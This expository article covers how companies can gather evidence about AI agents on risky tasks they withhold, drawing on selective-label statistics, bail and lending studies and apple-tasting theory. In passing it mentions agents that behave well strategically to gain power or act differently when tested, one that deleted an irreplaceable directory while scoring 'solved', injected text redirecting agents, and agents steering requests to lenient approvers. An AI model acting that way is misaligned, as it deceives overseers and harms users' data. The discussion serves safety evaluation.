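# Earning trust for AI agents when risky tasks are withheld from them

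## Why an agent kept off risky tasks has no record on them

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as editing files, sending messages or moving money. People tend to start an agent on easy tasks, log the results as its track record, and give it more freedom if that record is good. Suppose a company's accounts department lets an agent sort incoming invoices, match them to orders and flag the odd ones, but has a clerk make the payments. After a year, the company can judge the agent by thousands of sorted invoices, but it has no record of how the agent handles payments.

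Companies get advice to give agents low-risk tasks and keep them off risky ones. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to agents for small and medium-sized firms, lists invoice exception reports among the uses fit for a pilot and autonomous payment among the uses to avoid. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* classes financial transactions as irreversible, along with deleting data and sending messages. Operators may restrict an agent even when it is able to do the work. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes an agent that can run a whole repair workflow on a data platform, but its operators keep a human supervisor over it because some of the repair jobs are risky to run unwatched.

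A company that later wants to hand payments over to the agent would sensibly ask for evidence first. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a document with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists validated deployment and human oversight among its ten principles for managing the risks of agents. But the agent can only show how it performs on payments by making them, so the company can't get this evidence while it withholds permission.

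### Notation and a worked example

The stakes of a task x, written s(x), are what the company loses if the task goes wrong, including whatever it cannot undo. An approver, who may be a person or an automated check, sets D = 1 if the agent may act on the task and D = 0 if the task is withheld. The outcome Y is 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it succeeds, and the company sees Y only when D = 1. Somebody else may still do a withheld task, but the company learns nothing directly about the agent from the result. The expected loss from letting the agent do a task is s(x) multiplied by the probability that Y = 1.

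Now suppose 10,000 tasks arrive, of two kinds:

| Kind of task | Number | Failure rate | Cost of one failure | Expected failures | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine | 9,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Risky | 1,000 | 5% | 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| All | 10,000 | 0.59% | | 59 | 5,009 |

The approver allows only the routine tasks, so the log shows a failure rate of 0.1%. Those tasks account for 9 of the 5,009 units of loss that the agent would cause if it did everything, or less than 0.2%. If the approver knew exactly how much loss each failure would cause but assumed that the 0.1% rate applied to all tasks, the approver would forecast a loss of 109 units for the full workload, which is too low by a factor of about 46. Another 90,000 routine tasks would make the 0.1% estimate very precise but would not help the approver estimate the 5% failure rate on risky tasks.

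### Three gaps between the record and the withheld tasks

**Missing outcomes.** A task withheld from the agent (D = 0) has no outcome Y. Statisticians call such data selective labels because outcomes exist only for cases that an earlier decision let through. For example, when a judge refuses a defendant bail, there is no record of how that defendant would have behaved on release. The usual corrections require overlap, meaning that every kind of case has some chance of getting through. If a rule withholds all payments from the agent, there is no overlap for payments, and reweighting the sorting log cannot fix this.

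Sorting an invoice tests reading and matching. Paying one also requires picking the right account, refusing a forged change of bank details and not paying twice. Performance on one kind of task can be a weak predictor of performance on another, even when the settings look alike. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a numerical example for driverless cars, in which the assessor already has 200 failure-free scenarios from the new setting. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises confidence in the car from 0.844 to about 0.899. Further old scenarios add little, because the assessor's starting assumptions cap what old evidence can contribute. The method is conservative by design, so these figures are at the low end. But the example is also favourable, since the new setting had fewer adverse scenarios than the old (9% against 14%). An agent that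 moves from sorting invoices to paying them faces harder cases, so its old record probably deserves even less weight.

An agent may also handle the same task differently when more is at stake. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that many unsafe actions came late in long runs, when the agent's working memory was filling up and it cleared files to keep going. A short, easy task doesn't create that pressure. An agent might also behave well strategically, to get more power, and act differently once it had it. The *Singapore Consensus* calls for research on evaluations that still work when a model can tell that it is being tested. The probability that Y = 1 therefore depends on both the task and the circumstances in which the agent encounters it.

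These gaps need different remedies. Letting a few randomly chosen payments through would fill in missing outcomes and show how well skill transfers, but a strategic agent could behave well only on those few.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the company does let the agent make some payments, and none of them fails. If the true failure rate is p and the payments are independent, the chance of n clean payments in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

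n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, p ≈ 3/n.

If n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because any higher rate would produce n clean trials less than 5% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to tests of AI systems, where ruling out a 1% rate of harm takes 299 clean trials, and the number needed grows in inverse proportion to the rate being ruled out.

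Before the agent makes its first payment, n is zero, and any failure rate from 0 to 100% fits the data. Showing that it fails on no more than 0.1% of payments, its rate on routine tasks, would take about 3,000 payments without a failure, three times as many as the example contains. But that failure rate would still be too high, because a failed payment costs 100 times as much as a failed routine task. To match the expected loss per routine task, the agent would have to fail on only 1 in 100,000 payments, and showing that would take about 300,000 payments without a failure. Higher-stakes tasks therefore require more evidence, but they are usually scarcer.

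A small trial can expose a bad agent long before any trial of realistic size could certify a good one, and at a much lower expected loss. If the true failure rate on payments is 5%, then 59 payments give a 95% chance of at least one failure, at an expected loss of 295 units. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the baseline, which is the existing way of doing the task, whose performance the company knows and accepts. Conservative exploration means trying a new option only while total results stay close to what the baseline would have given.

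Aviation has long had the same problem. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that flight tests before certification might supply about 1,000 flights, while an aircraft type may later make 100 million or more. Its solution is for the regulator to require, at first, only enough confidence for perhaps six months of flying by a small fleet. Those months then supply the evidence for the next six with a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version for driverless cars, "confidence bootstrapping", which ties each stage of deployment to a cautious estimate of failure-free operation over a limited period ahead. Both schemes use a record on one kind of operation to justify more of the same kind, and both need a first stage of real operation. The invoice agent has had no such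 stage for payments.

The value of a clean record also depends on how thoroughly people looked for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, tells readers of a study that reported no harms to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them, how many patients they followed and for how long.

### What sandboxes, shadow mode and human sign-off can supply

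A sandbox is a copy of the working environment in which actions have no outside effect. It supplies outcomes for withheld kinds of task in any quantity, including disasters too rare or too expensive to wait for. The weakness is the copy. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, took 618 tasks in a simulated world of nine apps and planted up to four everyday hazards around each task without changing the task itself:

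- a person other than the user asks for a change to what the user wanted
- text inside a record tries to redirect the agent
- text invites the agent to make changes in an app that the task does not call for
- an action returns an error that does not reveal whether the action went through

With all the hazards present, the average pass rate over 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 96.6% to 56.0%. An accounts department faces similar hazards, such as a supplier who emails new bank details, or a payment that times out and that the agent might send again. Lia and Dipta conclude that a score in a test without hazards is an upper limit on real performance. The lower score doesn't estimate real performance either, because the researchers chose how many hazards to plant.

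Sandbox results also describe single attempts, while a deployment consists of many. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much this matters in tests of whether an agent can complete a dangerous multi-step task, where the risk is that the agent succeeds. Suppose the task has four milestones and the agent fails all ten of its attempts at each. If every failure in deployment sends the agent back to the start, those forty results support a completion risk of at most 1%, at 97.5% confidence, for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that limit for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent does no better in the states it reaches in deployment than in the prepared test states, which the test cannot check. Similarly, a company that relies on a sandbox record for live payments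 assumes that the agent is no more likely to fail in the states it reaches there than in those tested in the sandbox.

Shadow mode runs the agent on real tasks and logs what it would have done, while someone else acts. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) defines it as using real inputs with side effects blocked, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places it just before a limited live trial. Its great advantage is that the agent sees the real mix of tasks, including forged invoices. *The Integrator Advantage* calls shadow mode the most important discipline in a first deployment because it reveals missing data, fragile connections between systems, and corrections that employees had been making unnoticed.

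Shadow mode mostly measures agreement. In *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)* (2025), a human decides each task without seeing the AI's decision, and the score is the share of tasks on which the two match. Agreement is a different quantity from Y. The score goes up if clerk and agent would both pay a forged invoice, and down if only the agent would have stopped it. For a simple yes-or-no decision, the clerk's result can stand in for the agent's wherever the two agree. Where they disagree, the outcome of the agent's choice is again missing, and those tasks determine whether the agent is better or worse than the clerk. Tasks with many steps are harder still, because the comparison fails at the first step where the agent would have acted differently.

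Under human sign-off, the agent prepares the payment and a person approves it before the money moves. The outcomes of these payments reflect the agent and the approver together. Bad payments that the approver stops never show up as failures, and payments that the approver wrongly rejects have no outcome at all. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, describe human review as a backstop, so an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. A good record under sign-off therefore cannot by itself justify removing the sign-off. The approver's verdicts on individual proposals are more informative, provided they cover the right proposals. According to *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026), to learn the error rate of a rule that releases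 some AI answers unchecked, an organisation needs expert evaluations of the answers that the rule would release.

People also seem to want to approve an agent's actions most where a record of it acting alone would be most useful. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used an agent for five everyday tasks. Their wish to approve the agent's action beforehand was strongest for sending an email to a professor, at 4.65 out of 5. It was weaker for a task with higher stakes, checking which file to hand in as a final assignment, apparently because students could verify the result. The sample is small, but the pattern fits the invoice agent, which may sort and flag invoices but may not take the one action that nobody can undo.

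### Why one success rate hides costly failures

Even if the company had outcomes on every kind of task, combining them into one average would be misleading. An agent that did all 10,000 tasks in the example would succeed on 99.41% of them and lose 5,009 units. Another agent that also failed 59 tasks, all of them routine, would have the same success rate but lose only 59 units.

Rabanser and colleagues give a similar example of two file-management agents that are both right 80% of the time, but when wrong, one misplaces files and the other permanently deletes them. Their measurements suggest that raising average accuracy does not solve the problem. Across 15 models released over 24 months, accuracy rose substantially, while a combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability improved only a little. They keep safety out of that combined score because averaging would hide the danger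 of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%. They score safety separately, as one minus the product of a violation's probability and its average severity. On a simulated customer-service test, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation, which is a bad sign for using agents to pay invoices. The test had only 26 tasks, and a language model did the judging. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concluded that even leading agents were unreliable enough to pose risks and hamper deployment in many settings.

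The log may also record a success when the agent has done serious damage. In the 2,518 agent runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, across software engineering, computer use and science, a safety audit found 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. A simple keyword scan missed 77% of them. Failed runs were also hard to spot, because 84.1% of those in software engineering and computer use ended on a step that looked correct. In one run, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to compute. The automatic check scored the task as solved. A promotion rule sets the condition under which an agent gets riskier tasks or less checking, and one based only on solved tasks would have counted that run in the agent's favour.

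## Bail decisions: outcomes missing for the cases that were refused

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. To decide, the judge predicts what the defendant would do if released, such as miss the court date or commit another crime. The court learns whether the prediction was right only if the judge releases the defendant.

The term "selective labels" comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017). In machine learning, a label is the true outcome attached to a case. The researchers wanted to know whether an algorithm could predict defendants' behaviour better than judges do. Researchers can easily check an algorithm's risk scores against the defendants who went free, but those defendants are not a random sample, because judges released the ones who looked safe. An algorithm could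 do well on them and badly on the people in jail, and checking it against the released cases would not reveal the problem.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes the problem as a mismatch between two probabilities. Let X be everything in a defendant's file, let D = 1 mean that a judge released the defendant, and let Y = 1 mean that the defendant misses court or reoffends. A model trained on past releases estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the failure rate among released defendants with that file. Anyone planning a new release policy needs P(Y = 1 | X), the failure rate among all defendants with that file.

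An AI agent asking an approver to let it make a payment is like a defendant asking a judge for bail. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, asks how to evaluate an unproven AI system in a field where people currently trust only humans to decide, and identifies selective labels as the core obstacle. Bail is useful to study because the datasets are large and there are many judges who disagree with one another.

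### Scoring an algorithm against stricter judges

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), by the same five researchers, is the best-known study of the problem and examines bail in New York City. It relies on the fact that chance largely determines which judge hears a case. Two judges at the same court therefore see similar mixes of defendants, but one may release many more of them than the other. The more lenient judge releases some people whom the stricter judge would have jailed, and their outcomes are known.

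Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced a method called contraction that uses these extra outcomes. It starts with the defendants the lenient judge released, and the algorithm detains more of them until it releases as few people as a stricter judge. The figures below are invented and assume two judges who each see 1,000 defendants.

1. Find the judge with the highest release rate. This judge releases 900 of the 1,000 defendants, and 135 of the 900 fail.
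2. Rank those 900 by the algorithm's predicted risk, without using their outcomes.
3. Choose a stricter judge to compare with, who releases 700 of 1,000.
4. Have the algorithm jail the riskiest people on its list until 700 remain. At a target release rate of 70%, 300 of the 1,000 must be in jail. The lenient judge has already jailed 100, so the algorithm jails another 200.
5. Count the failures among the 700 who remain. If the 200 included 60 of the 135 failures, 75 are left, or 7.5% of the caseload.
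6. Compare this with the stricter judge, whose 700 releases produced 90 failures, or 9.0% of the caseload.

In this comparison, the algorithm has a sixth fewer failures than the judges at the same release rate. The release rates must be equal because any judge can reduce failures by jailing more people. Every outcome in the calculation is real, because the algorithm only removes people from a group whose behaviour the court has already seen.

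In one policy simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, using the algorithm's predictions cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The simulation does not show what would happen if judges were given the algorithm and could overrule it.

The researchers also considered whether the algorithm was predicting the right outcome. A judge may care especially about violent crime or racial inequity, and an algorithm that reduces total failures could still make those worse. In the simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and it was possible to achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities. A company comparing approval rules for an agent needs the same kind of check, because a rule that prevents more failures may still let through the most serious ones.

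For agents, the most important limit of contraction is that it can only evaluate policies stricter than the most lenient judge's. In the example, it cannot score a policy that releases 95% of defendants, because no judge released enough defendants to supply the outcomes. It also requires cases assigned to judges at random, judges who differ in leniency, and enough cases from the most lenient judge, whose caseload supplies all the data.

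A less obvious problem is that contraction scores the lenient judge and the algorithm acting together. The 100 people whom the lenient judge jailed stay in jail, even if the algorithm would have released some of them. This hardly matters if the two mostly agree about who is most dangerous, but the more they disagree, the less reliable the score is as a measure of the algorithm by itself.

### Why reweighting the released cases fails

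Inverse probability weighting is simpler than contraction and is probably the first method a statistician would try for selective labels. Suppose judges release half of the defendants with a certain kind of file. Each released defendant can then count twice, once for themselves and once for a similar person in jail. In general, each released case gets a weight of 1 / P(D = 1 | X), so the kinds of cases that judges rarely release count for more. The method works if released and jailed defendants with the same file are alike.

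Judges, however, see things that are not in the file. Suppose 200 defendants have identical files, but 100 of them show some warning sign in the courtroom, such as threatening a witness. If released, 40% of those with the sign would fail, compared with 10% of those without it. The judge notices the sign and releases 10 of the defendants who show it and 90 of those who don't.

That gives 100 releases, with 4 failures from the first group and 9 from the second, a failure rate of 13%. The judge released half of the 200 people, so reweighting counts each release twice and gives an estimate of 26 failures among 200 people, which is still 13%. If the judge had released everybody, there would have been 40 failures from the first group and 10 from the second, a rate of 25%, or about twice the estimate.

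*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) sets out two conditions needed to correct the bias, where U is whatever the judge knows that the file does not contain. First, among cases with the same X and U, the judge's decision must be unrelated to the outcome. Second, P(D = 1 | X, U) must be greater than zero for practically everyone, which is the overlap condition. Standard methods could correct the bias if U were in the data, but because U is missing, no reweighting based on X can remove it.

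Overlap can fail even when the file contains everything the judge knows. De-Arteaga and colleagues point to New Hampshire, where defendants arrested for murder or for violating a domestic violence protective order may be ineligible for release. If no judge ever releases such a defendant, P(D = 1 | X) is zero and the weight, which is one divided by that probability, is undefined. A model will still produce a risk score for these people, but only by extrapolating from others. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this is normal under selective labels, because the cases that people find easiest to refuse are the ones that never get an outcome.

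For agents, one of these two conditions can hold without the other. A human approver may learn from a phone call that a supplier is in dispute with the company, and never log it. An automated approver can log every input it uses, so there need be no U. But an automated check usually applies a fixed rule that always approves or always refuses requests of a given kind. Replacing the human approver with such a check would remove the hidden information, but also the overlap.

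### Differences in leniency as an instrument

Judges who disagree can do more than provide a test for an algorithm. Chen and colleagues treat the assignment of a case to a judge as an instrumental variable, or instrument: something that changes whether an outcome becomes visible without changing the outcome itself. With Z as the judge who gets the case, a valid instrument has to meet three conditions:

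- **Relevance:** judges differ in how readily they release people with the same file.
- **Independence:** among people with the same file, which judge they get is unrelated to their hidden features or to how they would behave.
- **Exclusion:** the judge affects the recorded outcome only by deciding whether to release the defendant.

In the example above, moving a caseload of 1,000 from the strict judge to the lenient one adds 200 releases and 45 failures. If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, the 200 people they disagree about have a failure rate of 22.5% (45 of 200). That is well above the 12.9% rate among the people the strict judge releases (90 of 700), as expected if the strict judge was refusing riskier people.

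Going from those 200 people to the whole caseload takes a much stronger assumption. Chen and colleagues show that the same ratio, which they write as

P(Y = 1 | X) = Cov(DY, Z | X) / Cov(D, Z | X),

gives the failure rate for everyone with file X if and only if one further condition holds. Among people with that file, the size of the disagreement between judges must be uncorrelated with the defendants' true risk. Judges would have to disagree about the safest defendants as much as about the riskier ones.

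That is hard to believe of judges who are trying to predict risk. In the example, it would mean that 90 of the 100 people the lenient judge jailed would fail if released, because 22.5% of all 1,000 defendants is 225 failures and the judge's 900 releases produced only 135. That could be true, but nothing in the data supports it. Chen and colleagues consider the assumptions needed for an exact answer too strong, and derive a range of possible answers for cases where those assumptions fail.

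Another approach is to use the failure rates at 70% and 90% release to extrapolate the rate at 100%, which would be the average risk across the caseload. No judge releases everyone, so this rate can't be observed directly. If the last 100 people fail at the same 22.5% rate as the previous 200, the caseload would have about 158 failures, or 15.8%. This is much lower than 22.5%, though both figures come from the same data. It is also probably too low, since the people even the lenient judge jailed are likely to be riskier than those only the strict judge jailed. The instrument is informative about cases where judges disagree, and the further an estimate goes beyond those cases, the more it depends on the chosen assumption.

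### Filling the gap with what experts agree on

De-Arteaga and colleagues use agreement among judges, rather than the disagreement that contraction and instruments rely on. If every experienced judge would refuse bail to a certain kind of defendant, perhaps the judges are right, and an analyst can fill in the missing outcome with the one they expected.

The method starts by training a model to predict the human decision, D, which is known for every case. Where the model puts the chance of a case's outcome being observed below some small threshold, the researchers fill in the label that the humans' decision implies. They then train a second model on the real and filled-in outcomes together, and may reweight the data to correct for the remaining selection bias. The key assumption is that experts are correct about the cases they decide consistently.

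De-Arteaga and colleagues tried this on a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which takes more than 15,000 calls a year. Call workers decide which reports to investigate. The data covered 83,311 referrals from 2010 to 2014, with over 800 variables for each. The outcome was whether the authorities removed the child from home within 730 days, which was known only for the referrals that workers chose to investigate. Filling in outcomes for the refusals that passed a 5% threshold made no difference to overall performance, probably because workers refused few calls predictably enough to pass it.

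In a second test, the researchers replaced part of the data with simulated decisions and outcomes in which workers confidently and correctly dismissed many more calls. A model trained only on investigated cases generalised badly to the dismissed calls. The problem showed only when the test data included the filled-in cases, and not in the model's scores on investigated cases alone.

The weakness is that experts can agree and still be wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues left the problem of shared misconceptions and biases for later work. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) includes simulations in which experts share a bias. When outcomes were missing for refused cases, its method of combining expert decisions with observed outcomes did best in every scenario except its known failure mode.

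A more basic objection for agents is that the method assumes a refusal means the human expected failure, while approvers often withhold a task because its stakes are high. A finance director who never lets an agent make payments may think it would get 99% of them right and still find the remaining 1% unacceptable. Recording all those payments as failures would misread the director's view. It would also be circular, since the company would treat its past refusals as evidence that the agent fails on payments, then use that evidence to keep refusing. Agreement among approvers can support at most a cautious placeholder for the missing outcomes.

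### Bounds on the missing outcomes

It is also possible to admit that the missing outcomes are unknown and calculate how much they could matter. Suppose an agent submits 1,000 requests. The approver allows 800, of which 16 fail, and withholds 200. The overall failure rate, if the agent had acted on every request, is

P(Y = 1) = 0.8 × P(Y = 1 | D = 1) + 0.2 × P(Y = 1 | D = 0).

The first probability on the right is 16 out of 800, or 2%. The second could be anything from 0 to 1. The overall failure rate would therefore be 1.6% (16 in 1,000) if none of the withheld tasks would have failed, and 21.6% (216 in 1,000) if all of them would have. These bounds require no assumptions about why the approver refused those tasks.

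The range is 20 percentage points wide because the approver withheld 20% of the requests. Collecting more requests under the same approval policy would not narrow it. Dividing failures by all requests would give 1.6%, the bottom of the range, because this counts each withheld task as a success. Analysts can make the same mistake with medical data when they treat untested patients as healthy.

To narrow the range, someone has to make an assumption about the withheld tasks. A natural one limits how much more often they fail than approved tasks do:

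| Withheld tasks fail at most | Most failures among the 200 | Upper limit on overall failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| as often as approved tasks | 4 | 2.0% |
| 5 times as often | 20 | 3.6% |
| 10 times as often | 40 | 5.6% |
| 50 times as often | 200 | 21.6% |

Assuming a factor of five lowers the upper limit from 21.6% to 3.6%. The lower limit is much more useful, but it depends entirely on an assumption that the company cannot confirm from the log. In the earlier example of 10,000 tasks, risky tasks failed at 50 times the rate of routine ones, so a factor of five would have been badly wrong. The calculation is probably more useful in reverse. If the company could accept an overall failure rate of 3%, it could tolerate 14 failures among the 200 withheld tasks, a rate of 7%. People who know the tasks can then debate whether a failure rate 3.5 times as high as on approved tasks is plausible.

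The 2% is an estimate from 16 failures, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2% to 3.2%. At the top of that interval, a factor of five gives an overall limit of 5.8% instead of 3.6%. More data would narrow this interval, but the difference in stakes matters more. If a failure on a withheld task loses 100 units and a failure on an approved one loses 1, the expected loss lies anywhere between 16 and 20,016 units. Even with the factor of five, it could be as high as 2,016 units, with 2,000 of them from the withheld tasks.

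Random assignment can narrow the range without any guess about the withheld tasks. Suppose the 1,000 requests went at random to two approvers, 500 each. The lenient one approved 450, with 12 failures, and the strict one approved 350, with 4. Since both received the same mix of requests, the lenient approver's half puts the overall rate between 12 and 62 failures in 500, or 2.4% to 12.4%, a range 10 points wide instead of 20. The strict approver's half gives a range of 0.8% to 30.8%, which doesn't narrow it further. It could help if the strict approver were the more lenient one on some kinds of task, because the analyst can calculate the range for each kind separately and use whichever approver gives the narrower one. Chen and colleagues derive the tightest such ranges for cases with several decision-makers, extending bounds that the economist Charles Manski introduced in 1990.

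The newest results concern comparisons between algorithms. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study an algorithm's frontier, the best available combinations of accuracy for two groups and fairness between them. They warn that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes may be too high where accuracy matters most. This is a problem for regulation because the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, and the documentation may leave out the cases most relevant to the decision.

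Liu and colleagues prove that the frontier can be determined exactly if selection depends only on recorded features and every kind of case has at least some fixed, nonzero chance of being observed. If nothing is known about the selection, the frontier usually can't be determined exactly, but for certain measures of accuracy and fairness they describe every frontier consistent with the data. They can also check whether any possible set of missing outcomes would put an existing yes-or-no algorithm on the frontier. If none would, they construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

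The second result means that we can sometimes firmly conclude which of two policies is better without the missing data. For example, suppose a new approval rule would withhold 50 of the 800 approved requests, including 10 of the 16 failures. The old and new rules both withhold the same 200 requests, so how the agent would have done on those doesn't affect the comparison. The new rule prevents 10 failures and gives up 40 successes. Contraction works for a similar reason. A log of approved tasks can be good evidence for restricting an agent further, but a company considering promotion wants to know about tasks that the current rule withholds.

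### Approvers in the judges' place

A company with several approvers could copy the bail studies fairly directly. It would assign requests to approvers at random, log every decision and outcome, and look at the requests that lenient approvers allow and strict ones refuse. In the example with 500 requests each, the lenient approver allowed 100 more requests and saw 8 more failures, so the estimated failure rate on the disputed requests is 8%, compared with 1.1% on the requests the strict approver allowed. The estimate is rough because there were so few failures, with a 95% interval from about 0% to 16%, but it provides some evidence about tasks the strict approver would have withheld.

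The conditions for an instrument are easier to break in an office than in a court. Companies tend to send difficult requests to senior staff, which ruins the comparison between approvers unless the log records what made those requests difficult. Approvers may also change the plan before allowing it, or watch the agent while it works. The outcome then depends on who approved the task as well as on whether it was approved, which violates exclusion. An agent that can tell who is on duty might save its doubtful requests for the lenient approver, so the approvers would no longer see the same mix of requests. Hiding the approver's name from the agent and logging edits separately from approvals would help with the last two problems. An approver who clicks "yes" without reading the request also counts as lenient for this purpose.

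A bail dataset contains thousands of people who make their own choices, while an agent's record may come from one model run thousands of times. If that model misreads foreign bank details, it will probably make the same mistake on every such payment. The disputed requests could show a low failure rate because few of them involved a foreign account, so an average over 100 requests would be weaker evidence than an average over 100 separate people.

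Withheld agent tasks also differ from refused bail in that somebody else usually does them, but that person's results don't show how the agent would have done. Suppose a clerk handles the 200 withheld requests and fails on 2. Adding these to the agent's 16 failures gives 18 in 1,000, or 1.8%, which is the failure rate of the agent and clerk working together under the current rule. If the agent handled all 1,000 requests alone, its failure rate could still be anywhere from 1.6% to 21.6%.

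The clerk's 1% failure rate on the withheld tasks gives the company a baseline, which courts lack for the people they jail. To match it, the agent would have to fail on those tasks half as often as it does on the approved ones, even though the approver presumably withheld them because they were harder or more dangerous. So before running any trial, the company knows what failure rate the agent has to match, but not whether the agent would match it.

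These methods work only for tasks that at least one approver sometimes allows. If every approver refuses every payment, contraction has no lenient approver to start from, and there is no disagreement to use as an instrument. Expert consistency could give an estimate only by assuming that a unanimous refusal reveals the outcome, and bounds without further assumptions would leave every value possible. Companies often create this situation deliberately, because a ban on a whole class of tasks is easy to write and enforce. To get an estimate, the company must either assume something about how payments relate to the tasks the agent already does, or start approving some payments, perhaps at random.

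## Lending: approving some refusals at random to learn what was missed

Lenders have the same problem as courts, because a bank finds out whether an applicant would repay only by making the loan. But a bank can get the missing information by lending to a few of the people it would normally refuse and accepting the extra defaults. One lender in South Africa and another in Spain have done this, and researchers published the results.

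### How a refusal confirms itself

Suppose a lender wants to serve any group of applicants that defaults less than 20% of the time. It makes ten trial loans to taxi drivers, whose true default rate is 10%, and three of them default. The lender estimates the rate at 30% and stops lending to taxi drivers, so it never collects the repayment data that would correct the estimate. The chance of three or more defaults in ten is about 7%. A lender that made ten trial loans to each of 50 groups with the same true default rate would expect to permanently exclude three or four of them.

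A lender that underestimates a group's risk soon finds out, because it keeps lending to the group. If the group's true default rate is 40% and the first ten borrowers all happen to repay, later borrowers will soon default. *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes the same asymmetry in machine-learning models that train on their own approvals. Defaults correct a model that approves too many people, but a model that wrongly rejects people keeps rejecting them because it gets no data on whether they would have repaid.

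Collecting more data under the same rule doesn't help. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) simulates a new bank that needs 70% of its borrowers to repay. The bank first lends only to people above a cutoff on the FICO scale, a US credit score, then trains a model on their repayments and lends according to the model. With a first cutoff of 650 or higher, on a scale from 300 to 820, the model's decisions were essentially useless, however much data the bank collected. Lower cutoffs did better, but with any fixed cutoff the bank never learns about the people below it.

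Kilbertus and colleagues also proved that a lender cannot reach the best rule if it starts out too strict and never updates its rule to approve a kind of applicant it previously refused. Common learning algorithms can behave this way once they fit their training data perfectly, because a wrongly refused applicant never shows up as an error.

### Apple tasting

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992) modeled the problem as a mathematical game in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*. Apples arrive one at a time, and the learner must taste each one or throw it away. Tasting a rotten apple and throwing away a good one both count as mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it, which is called one-sided feedback. In lending, tasting corresponds to approving the loan.

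The theory compares the taster with an ordinary learner that is told the right answer every time. Suppose the ordinary learner would make at most M₊ mistaken approvals and M₋ mistaken refusals. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) restates a result from Helmbold and colleagues, who proved that a taster can keep its expected number of mistakes over T apples to at most M₊ + 2√(T M₋).

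1. Run the ordinary learner, but whenever it would refuse, approve anyway with probability q.
2. On average, these extra approvals add at most qT mistaken approvals.
3. Each of the M₋ errors goes unnoticed until a random approval exposes it, which takes 1/q tries on average. That adds at most M₋/q mistaken refusals.
4. The sum qT + M₋/q is smallest when q = √(M₋/T), where it equals 2√(T M₋).

The table below uses M₋ = 4 and leaves out M₊. In the last row, a mistaken approval costs 100 times as much as a mistaken refusal, so the best q becomes √(M₋/(100T)).

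| Cases (T) | Relative cost of a mistaken approval | Best q | Extra mistaken approvals, at most | Mistaken refusals, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1 | 2% | 200 | 200 |
| 40,000 | 1 | 1% | 400 | 400 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.2% | 20 | 2,000 |

With four times as many cases, the mistakes only double, so the learner's error rate halves. The last row is closer to an AI agent's situation. When approvals are dangerous, the learner should try few of them, and as a result it makes ten times as many mistaken refusals.

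How much the learner needs to taste depends on the problem. If exactly one kind of apple is rotten, the learner can taste everything and make one mistake. If exactly one kind is good and there are infinitely many kinds, the learner has to keep trying apples it expects to be rotten, and its mistakes grow with √T. Raman and colleagues proved that when some fixed rule fits every case, the lowest achievable number of mistakes either stays constant, grows with √T or grows in proportion to T. With noisy outcomes, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best rule grows roughly with √T whenever learning is possible. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (November 2026), the learner chooses which case to decide next, as a company with a backlog of withheld tasks could.

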